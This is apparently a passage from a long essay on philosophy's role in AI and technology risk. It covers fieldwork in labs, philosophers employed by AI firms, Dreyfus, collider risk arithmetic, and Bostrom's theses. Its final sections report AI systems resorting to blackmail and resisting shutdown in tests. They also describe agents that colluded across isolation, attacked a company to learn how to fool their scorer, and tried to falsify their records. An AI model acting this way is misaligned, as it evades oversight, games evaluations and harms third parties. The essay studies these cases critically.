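One of their findings in systems biology shows how this can change a philosophical claim. The modellers studied networks of chemical reactions inside cells, such as the one that breaks down sugar in yeast, and wrote differential equations for how the amount of each chemical changes over time. To a philosopher reading the finished papers, this looks like mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by describing its parts and how they interact. The models clearly identify the parts and have equations for their interactions, so the philosopher would naturally judge them by how well they capture the real mechanism.

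In the laboratories, Nersessian and MacLeod saw the modellers gradually give up the aim of reproducing a whole system well enough to make reliable predictions. The modellers rarely had the data they needed, especially measurements taken at successive times. The experimentalists who could have supplied these had other priorities, and the available computers could not handle everything the modellers wanted to include. So the modellers simplified the network, picked a few variables and adjusted the model until it fitted those well. They often left things out to improve the fit, even when this made the biology less realistic.

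By the end, it was often unclear whether a model represented the mechanism in the cell. The modellers said they had reached a "system-level" understanding. Nersessian and MacLeod take this to mean that the modellers understood how certain quantities vary together but had not explained the behaviour of the whole system. They conclude that it is more reasonable to judge these models by the modellers' goals and constraints than by how well they explain mechanisms.

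The published papers left out some important simplifications and, usually, the earlier versions of the network. In public, the modellers often called for much larger and more realistic models, which made their small ones harder to understand from the papers alone.

The descriptive part of this finding is stronger than the normative part. A lack of data explains why the modellers settled for less, but someone who needs to know the mechanism to design a drug, for example, can still say that the models fall short. The same distinction would apply at an AI company. An observer might learn that a team dropped a difficult safety test because it had only a week before release. The deadline would explain the decision, but it would also give outsiders a reason to trust the remaining tests less.

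### Studying a team and serving on one

Nersessian and MacLeod observed scientists to answer philosophical questions. Other philosophers go into the field to help with other people's problems. Robert Frodeman and Adam Briggle call for more of this field philosophy, which starts from problems outside the university and addresses the people they affect. In *Philosophy of the Field, in the Field*, Wylie (2023) describes several forms of it. Some philosophers help researchers from different disciplines understand one another, some question a field's habits from its edge, and some advise on difficult decisions, such as how to conserve wildlife.

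Nancy Tuana uses the term embedded philosophy for work in which the philosopher belongs to the research team and helps set its agenda. She says this often calls for analyzing knowledge and ethics together, because technical choices can contain moral ones. For example, a team that models average floods and ignores the worst ones has already chosen which losses to study. A philosopher on the team can point this out before the work begins, but she also becomes partly responsible for the result, which makes her a less detached witness to it.

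Wylie's own field is archaeology, where some philosophers have been useful and others have not. In the early 1970s some archaeologists adopted philosophical theories of explanation to make their work more scientific. The philosopher Morgan reviewed one of their books in 1973 and insisted that untrained people were bound to misuse such ideas. The archaeologists replied that he knew too little about their problems to help, and many in the field came to dismiss philosophy as elitist. Merrilee Salmon, a philosopher who had talked with archaeologists for years, explained much of the same philosophy in two articles that archaeologists received well. In 1982 she published a new account of how archaeologists reason from evidence.

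Wylie spent her summers excavating, mainly at Fort Walsh, a former police post in Saskatchewan. By the mid-1980s some theorists were arguing that archaeologists create their facts, since they need assumptions even to recognise something as evidence. The people she dug with already knew that they needed assumptions to identify a post-hole. They also knew that their finds often didn't fit those assumptions and could force them to revise their categories. Wylie concluded that the charge of circularity fails because the assumptions archaeologists use to identify evidence usually differ from the theory they are testing. A dating method based on physics, for example, doesn't depend on a theory about why people abandoned a village. Separate kinds of evidence can also contradict one another and so expose a mistake.

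A philosopher could ask the same thing about safety tests in which one AI model grades another. If the two models learned from similar text, they may share the same blind spots, and the grade would be a weaker check than it seems.

### An anthropologist among AI builders

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in American AI laboratories in 1986. The people she observed built expert systems, programs that used explicit rules to imitate the judgment of a specialist such as a doctor. To get the rules, the builders interviewed a specialist, often only one, and translated the answers into code. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe reported that the builders treated knowledge as something explicit that they could extract from an expert's head. This left out tacit knowledge, including much that experts know only because they work among colleagues. The builders complained that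 extraction was slow, but few concluded that they had misunderstood what knowledge is.

Forsythe also compared what the builders told her with what she saw. When she asked about their work, they described designing and writing programs, but they also spent much of their time in meetings, on email and on running the laboratory, which they did not count as real work. She thought the same habit of overlooking social life affected their programs.

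The builders knew far more about the software than Forsythe did, but she noticed an assumption they did not regard as one. Her findings do not apply directly to language models, which nobody builds from rules taken from interviews. Researchers today may make comparable assumptions about what it means for a model to have a goal or understand an instruction, but someone would have to observe them to find out.

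### Observing the people who warn of extinction

Before she turned to AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed had seen how much outside opinion can differ from practice. In an interview with UCLA DataX, she recalls that many Americans believed everyone in China had a single morality score and that companies freely passed data to the government. Her interviews in China showed that officials and companies negotiated over data and often held back. Some city governments were wary of using company data they could not verify.

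In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a university club, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and take a job building language models, while still reading the community's research. Donors have helped the community grow, including Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

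Their study is about risk analysts themselves. It can't show that the analysts are wrong, since people can learn true claims from a club or a forum. It is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the analysts' agreement. If ten researchers in ten organisations all formed their views from the same few books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had investigated separately. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, had links to effective altruism.

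The community may be less uniform than this suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims, but McLean found more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this opposition is, and they are not ethnography by Nersessian and MacLeod's standards, because nobody watched the experts at work. Ahmed's team has also begun studying how alignment researchers work, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she presented the study.

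Observers also bring their own opinions. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents Ahmed as thinking that the AI safety community sustains itself by constantly renewing its sense of urgency. A reader who knows she is a critic can look for evidence she might have underrated, just as a reader of McLean can keep in mind that an AI safety organisation published the interviews.

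### Philosophers on the payroll

Cycorp, an AI company that spent decades trying to encode human common sense in formal logic, employed philosophers as "ontological engineers". Many more philosophers now work in the industry. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), last updated in July, lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman about to join them, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind.

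In April 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, announced that he would join Google DeepMind in May. His job title is "Philosopher", and Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* lists his subjects as machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. He kept a part-time post at Cambridge. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* quotes him as welcoming "the resources and urgency" of being inside a leading laboratory. He didn't say in his announcement whether he would see unreleased models or take part in decisions about releasing them.

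Philosophers' jobs with AI firms vary greatly in how much access they give to engineers. Samuel Elgin, who occasionally consults for such firms, wrote in a comment on the Daily Nous list that he gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on weak points in its argument and reports on how well it reasoned. He says the programming is completely beyond him. His work uses a philosopher's skills well, but he could do much of it without meeting an engineer.

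Carlsmith works on the constitution for Claude, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. He previously wrote reports on AI systems that seek power while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that his picture of how to make AI safe was rather abstract, and that he wanted to see what it would be like to put it into practice and what it might be missing. Wylie gives a similar reason for going into the field.

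He also acknowledges an argument that the job may matter less than it seems. Better instructions would not prevent most of the danger he worries about, which comes from systems that disobey their instructions. The work might still bring him into contact with the people trying to make models obey.

Philosophers hired by a company to improve a product or advise on it are closer to Tuana's embedded philosopher than to Nersessian's observers. Nobody has asked them to keep systematic field notes on their colleagues, and the company might object if they published any.

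### Can an employee be an independent witness?

Carlsmith's pay includes shares in Anthropic, so he could lose money if the company slowed down for the sake of safety. When a reader pressed him on this, he agreed the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his own and his family's security, but said he might give them up later. He also planned to live in a way that would let him leave the company comfortably. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his own shares hardly affected his judgment, but a second reader pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them.

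The same employee thought his social surroundings, his secure job and the pleasure of being in the know put more pressure on his judgment than money did. Giving up shares would not remove those pressures. A university post does not guarantee distance from the industry either, since Shevlin (2026) lists a $50,000 research gift from Google on his résumé. Nersessian's team had public funding from the US National Science Foundation, and none of the laboratories it studied paid its salaries.

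Confidentiality limits what an insider can report. Under his arrangement with Anthropic, Carlsmith needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He is therefore freer to share his opinions on existential risk than the observations that would make him a useful witness. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee who resigned over what he saw as broken ethical promises, shows how confidentiality can weaken an insider's account. He refuses to quote private conversations without permission, warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them, and says he cut material that would have supported his case.

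A philosopher inside a company may also adopt her colleagues' assumptions. Carlsmith replies that he published his main views before joining and will keep talking to people who disagree. But he declines to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. Readers can compare his later writing with his earlier work, but they couldn't tell from this whether a change came from new evidence or from his colleagues' influence. Confidentiality might also prevent him from sharing that evidence. Outside observers run a similar risk, which is why Nersessian and MacLeod had several people check each interpretation.

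Critics also accuse companies of ethics-washing, or using ethicists to look responsible without changing anything important. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) claims that companies typically hire ethicists to approve the latest project, then refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, makes a related charge against her own profession. *How can we know if you are serious?* (2025) provides some evidence for the suspicion: technology firms have advertised new ethics offices and later closed them, and have fired prominent researchers who warned about bias.

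This record is a good reason not to treat a hire as proof that a company is careful. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular philosopher's work is good, since the same appointment can improve both a company's reputation and its product. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticizing AI can also become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody. If that is right, somebody has to help choose those values, though not necessarily someone the company pays. To test the accusation of ethics-washing, an outsider would need to know what the philosophers recommended and what the company did next. An independent ethnographer could find out, if the company let her attend meetings and publish her findings.

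Carlsmith's essay is some evidence against the view that companies hire only people who will reassure the public. He wrote that AI of the kind Anthropic builds has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He showed the essay to Anthropic, then published it before he started work there. It therefore shows what the company will accept from a new employee, but not whether he would feel able to write such an essay after several years there.

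### Learning about machines that do not exist yet

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that watching engineers in 2026 can teach us much about superintelligence. Nersessian and MacLeod's work on biomedical engineering offers a partial answer, because those engineers also drew conclusions about something they could not study directly. To learn how blood flow affects arteries, they grew the cells that line an artery on slides and ran fluid over them. They knew this setup left out features of the artery wall that affect how the cells work. For about twenty years nobody could engineer living tissue in three dimensions, so they kept using slides, which they justified by pointing out that these cells are the ones in direct contact with the blood. They later built artificial vessel walls and could check the earlier results.

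Philosophers usually described reasoning by analogy as finding a familiar case that resembles the puzzling one. Nersessian and MacLeod saw engineers build the familiar case themselves, choosing which features to copy and defending each choice. AI researchers do something similar when they put a current model in an artificial situation, such as one where it could gain by deceiving its users, to learn how a more capable system might behave. A philosopher in the room could ask which features of the future system the experiment copies, which it leaves out, and why the researchers think the omissions don't matter. She might find that they have good reasons they never published, or that they chose the set-up because it was easy to run.

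The comparison is also limited, because the engineers tested their ideas in animals and could compare their artificial vessels with real arteries, whereas nobody can compare a present-day model with a superintelligence. A philosopher doing fieldwork can learn how strong the researchers' grounds are for their inference, but cannot supply the missing comparison.

Some premises in arguments about extinction concern people, and fieldwork is better suited to these. One such premise is Coxon's claim that competitors skip oversight steps. An observer who spent a year in two or three companies could see how often this happens, who objects and whether anyone listens. She would have to be careful about predicting what the same people would do in an emergency unlike any they had faced. Her findings about particular models might also be out of date before she finished analyzing her interviews, but how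 a company decides whether to delay a release may change more slowly.

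## When philosophers spoke about a technology, how did their claims fare?

Some of the claims philosophers have made about new technologies are old enough to check in 2026. Hubert Dreyfus wrote about early AI, three Oxford researchers wrote about the Large Hadron Collider, and Nick Bostrom wrote about the goals of intelligent machines. All of them made several claims, and some fared much better than others, so it is more useful to judge each claim separately than to ask whether the philosopher was right.

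### Dreyfus and the alchemists

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was a philosopher with no programming background, but his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through this connection to evaluate its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field to alchemy. Alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

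Dreyfus began with the builders' forecasts. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Eight years later, Dreyfus found that progress was far behind schedule. In its last official game, in October 1960, the chess program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

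Other researchers made similarly optimistic forecasts. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Another researcher expected in 1957 that a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance within about two years, but in 1963 a specialist still saw no versatile reading machine coming. IBM's Deep Blue did eventually beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus could notice that these forecasts were failing just by reading them and comparing them with the results.

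Dreyfus's explanation of the failures was more ambitious. The programs he studied followed explicit rules in separate steps. In chess, the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so a program cannot examine them all. Dreyfus argued that a human player first uses cues at the edge of her attention to notice that part of the board looks promising, and only then works out particular moves. He also thought that people grasp which features of a problem are essential and can leave words ambiguous until a situation requires more precision. In his view, digital computers could do none of this.

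From this he concluded that computers could be programmed to handle simple association and simple formal problems, including draughts, but could handle chess, go and difficult mathematics only to a small extent. He thought no digital computer could translate ordinary language from its context or recognise varied or distorted patterns. He argued that significant progress on these harder activities would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, of which the human brain was the only known example, and that "the boundary is near".

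### Papert's reply and the chess game

In a furious rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of conflating three claims: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert was right to separate these, because even if computers have a limit, researchers may be far from reaching it.

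Papert thought that Dreyfus knew too little about programming to say where any limit was. Dreyfus had treated draughts and chess as different kinds of problem, because a program can search much further ahead in draughts. Papert took 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for draughts, and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead would then involve about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess, a gap that a faster computer can overcome. Papert complained that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

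He also noticed that Dreyfus mostly cited early papers reprinted in anthologies. Harry Collins later found that people who know a science only from its publications miss much of what its practitioners know. Dreyfus taught at MIT, where some AI researchers worked, so he could have learned more about recent programs by asking them.

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT. Dreyfus lost, in a game usually dated to 1967. A newsletter printed the moves beside his statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. This was a reasonable defence of that sentence, but he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that AI was near its limits. According to Papert, Greenblatt's program played creditable tournament chess, which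 was better evidence against Dreyfus than his loss in a single game.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of suggesting, in a 1962 article, that his chess forecast had almost come true. Papert replied that the article was about rules that helped people find winning combinations, not about a chess-playing computer. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a paper that frankly described existing chess programs as mediocre, and Dreyfus himself quoted that description. Dreyfus was right that the forecast was failing, but he had poor grounds for accusing Simon of hiding this.

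His main claims fared as follows:

| Claim in 1965 | The AI of his day | The systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' forecasts were far behind schedule | Right | Computers mastered chess, but decades late |
| Programs based on explicit rules would struggle with language and perception | Largely right | Still plausible, since the successful systems learn from examples |
| Digital computers could make only limited progress in chess | In doubt within about two years | Wrong |
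| Digital computers could not translate from context or recognise varied patterns | No program could yet do either well | Wrong |
| The boundary of progress was near | Wrong about chess, but translation remained poor for many years | Wrong |

Dreyfus saw AI stagnating in games, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks had since overtaken people in all of these except problem solving. That exception now looks doubtful, since AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Neural networks may not have overtaken people at translating poems, but Dreyfus had ruled out much more modest achievements.

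Hubert Dreyfus's admirers can reply that neural networks succeeded because they do what he said rule-based programs could not. A later essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described two schools of AI. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics and concentrated on learning. The success of learning systems supports Hubert's diagnosis of why the programs of 1965 got stuck.

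It does not support his claim about digital computers, because neural networks run on them. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physical processes, but he thought the calculations would take far too long. He did not foresee that engineers could get much of the same behaviour without simulating the brain's chemistry.

Dreyfus has recently become popular again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes people citing him as a philosopher who foresaw AI's current difficulties and suffered professionally for it. But the programs he criticized worked very differently from today's, so a critic of language models needs evidence about those models.

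### The collider and the flawed argument

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists published analyses explaining why this would not happen. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how much any such analysis can reassure us. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed.

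Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound, or it can happen while the argument is unsound. These possibilities exclude each other and leave nothing out, so their probabilities add up to the total risk:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that one. If P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound, then P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A). Treating the other possibility in the same way gives the formula that Ord and colleagues used:

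P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), because its authors calculate the risk on the assumption that their own reasoning is correct.

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

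The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of 1 in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower figure in the report would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that number replaced 1 in a billion and the two guesses about flaws stayed the same, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

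Ord and colleagues needed no new physics for this, because the formula follows from the rules of probability and they took the physicists' figure as given. They then asked how often careful arguments go wrong, which people can study in any subject. One statistical estimate suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts implied that about 1 to 2% of doses were wrong, even though lives depended on them.

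"Probing the Improbable" sorts possible mistakes into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. A calculation mistake led to the loss of a spacecraft on its way to Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

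The most relevant example came from an earlier American collider, the RHIC. Its defenders had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying planets or stars. In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a real flaw in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

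### What physicists can answer

Both of the extra numbers in the illustration are guesses, and a physicist can challenge each of them.

Retractions in medicine and mistakes on drug charts may be a poor guide to how often physicists get a safety argument wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. But one analysis for the RHIC particle collider needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake in the whole argument.

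Physicists can also reduce the chance of a fatal flaw by giving several arguments for the same conclusion. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. Even if this were wrong, known physics suggested that the black holes could not lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario required. If that were also wrong, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

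If each of these three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The failures are probably not completely independent, since the same physicists made the arguments and could have shared a mistaken assumption. But Ord and colleagues agree that the arguments together are much stronger than any one of them.

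The remaining input, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is even harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the reasoning about cosmic rays, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the limit of 2 in a billion in the earlier RHIC analysis. A physicist might therefore say that 1 in 1,000 is far too high. If the right number were 1 in a million, the total in the illustration would be about 2 in a billion.

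Ord and colleagues reply that somebody has to argue for the lower number. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a risk that low without a substantial argument. Their method identifies the probability that needs to be estimated, but the argument for any particular estimate would have to come largely from physics.

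They also applied their reasoning to themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the combined estimate in their illustration would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's own figure.

Their general claim, that a safety report's figure is not the total risk, has held up because it is mathematical. Their doubts about this collider are harder to assess, because its years of running without catastrophe were almost certain whether the risk was 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

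The reasoning applies only partly to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. At such levels, a small chance that the argument is flawed makes little difference. Ord and colleagues say it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

The formula matters more for someone who is nearly certain of disaster. Suppose an AI catastrophe is 99% likely if her argument is sound and 5% likely if it is flawed, and there is a 30% chance that it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 71%. A philosopher whose reasoning leads her to near-certainty should therefore lower her estimate to account for the chance that her reasoning is wrong.

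### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom made two claims about intelligent machines in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and again in *Superintelligence*. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant at science and have no goal except making paperclips.

The other is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of things useful for many goals includes continuing to operate, acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published a similar argument in 2008, so the idea did not come only from a philosopher.

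Some philosophers reject orthogonality because they think any sufficiently rational being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A being could have all these skills without caring about morality. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend but also more modest. It implies that a highly intelligent system with a terrible goal is possible, but not that engineers are likely to build one. Getting from the two theses to a catastrophe requires further premises, which Joe Carlsmith later set out one by one.

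In 2016, Oren Etzioni and his critics Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell argued over whether AI experts agreed with *Superintelligence*, but their exchange did little to test either thesis. Of Etzioni's respondents, 92% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, but most of them had said only that it would take more than 25 years. Dafoe and Russell objected that such people may still be worried about it. They cited a survey Bostrom had used, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

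But neither survey included a question about orthogonality or instrumental convergence, so even a unanimous answer would not have supported or undermined either thesis. Respondents who answered "more than 25 years" also cannot be proved right before 2041.

### Turner's theorems and Gallow's objection

Alexander Turner and colleagues tested instrumental convergence more directly, using mathematics, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied idealised agents that move between situations and collect rewards. They proved that in many environments where an agent can be switched off, the agent does best by keeping its options open for most possible goals.

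Suppose, for example, that being switched off leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose between two others. If its goal is picked at random in a way that favours no outcome, each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the better choice for two-thirds of goals. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, it would be the better choice for 99% of goals.

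The theorems concern agents that have randomly chosen goals and always make the best possible choice. Real AI systems don't always choose best, and engineers don't pick their goals at random. Training might make a system far more or far less willing to be switched off than a random goal would. The theorems therefore support the idea that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, but they don't predict what any particular trained system will do.

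In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He found that such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

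Gallow and Turner agree more than this may suggest, since both find that random goals favour keeping options open. They differ mainly over how much this shows. If an agent has a thousand possible plans, a plan to seize resources could be several times more likely than the average plan and still be very unlikely. Whether real situations resemble this case or the example with 99 outcomes on one side is an empirical question that neither set of proofs settles. Answering it will require studying AI systems, though nobody had to build one to take part in the exchange.

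### What AI systems have done since

Bostrom wrote before anyone had built systems that could pursue complicated tasks on their own. By 2025 researchers could test such systems in artificial situations. Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional office when they faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with their employer's. Palisade Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down mid-task.

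These results fit instrumental convergence, but they have other possible explanations. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test and told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the interference disappeared. The models may have interfered in the original test because the instructions left that priority unclear. A model in a fictional office may also be continuing a kind of story that appears often in its training data.

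The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is harder to dismiss, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had set up the situation to tempt them. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

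The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed, apparently wrongly, that an automatic scorer would also check their methods. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

This incident is some of the best evidence so far for a limited form of instrumental convergence. The agents had many different tasks, yet they sought the same means without being asked to, such as information about the scorer, help from other agents and influence over the records. But all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, and they came from only a few models. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with very different final goals, so the incident is evidence for only a small part of it.

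The agents' treatment of one another fits Bostrom's argument less neatly. METR found that some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to learn something useful for the group. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that several volunteers ended their own runs early. Bostrom's argument allows an agent to sacrifice itself if this serves its goal. Whether the argument fits these agents therefore depends on whether they were trying to pass their own tasks or to help the whole group, and their training may have given them no settled goal of either kind.

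A reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler alternative to talk of rogue agents, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped. But this interpretation is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not require malice or a wish to survive for its own sake.

The incident also bears on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so understanding a rule did not ensure that they followed it. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the report, quotes that agent's reasoning that the activity was malicious. Both behaviours are compatible with the thesis. Because it allows so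 many outcomes, it is hard to refute, and Bostrom deserves less credit for it than he would for a precise prediction that came true.

Cotra had expected to find that the agents wanted to steal answers. Bostrom's theses would not have helped her correct this expectation, since stealing answers is also a useful way to pass a test. She now thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that the most advanced agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. Her prediction will be easier to check than her judgment of the incident.

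METR's evidence has limits too. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators also could not establish why the agents behaved as they did. The agents may have worked out that fooling the scorer would help, or training may have rewarded similar tricks until these became a habit. Instrumental convergence is about the first possibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, search the training data and test the effect of removing parts of it. Such experiments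 could help separate the two explanations, but they would require access to the models and skill in training them, neither of which Bostrom needed to state his theses.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

Dreyfus, Ord and Bostrom are well known partly because their claims were striking and people kept arguing about them. Philosophers who made dull claims that turned out to be true, or wild ones that were soon forgotten, rarely appear in histories of technology. The share of claims these three got right therefore cannot show how reliable philosophers are in general.

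Dreyfus's own paper gives a less famous example, the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1959 claim that machines could already play a good game of chess. Dreyfus traced the claim to exaggerated reports of what the programs could do. Scriven and Dreyfus erred in opposite directions but for a similar reason, since neither had an accurate picture of the best programs. People who know only one philosopher's record might generalise from it, concluding from Dreyfus that philosophers are too sceptical of technology or from Bostrom that they are too alarmed by it.

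The sample also can't include a warning of extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it. A long list of predicted disasters that didn't happen is therefore weaker evidence against such warnings than it looks, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence that the RHIC was safe.

A fairer study would choose the claims before anyone knew how they had turned out, as forecasting tournaments do. A researcher could take every article about computers in a few philosophy journals from 1960 to 1980, list each claim that later events could test, and ask people who did not know the authors to score them. She would also need scores for engineers' claims from the same years, because otherwise she might blame philosophers for mistakes that Simon and Gelernter also made.

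## How can one test whether a speculative risk argument rests on technical fact?

Dreyfus and Bostrom both made some claims that they could support by reasoning and others that depended on how machines behave. Anyone judging their arguments has to separate the two. This is especially hard with a speculative risk argument, which claims that a technology could cause a catastrophe that has never happened, often by means that do not yet exist. Experiments and records can bear on many of the steps in such an argument, even though no experiment can safely test its conclusion.

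### A procedure

A patient reader can do most of the following without technical training:

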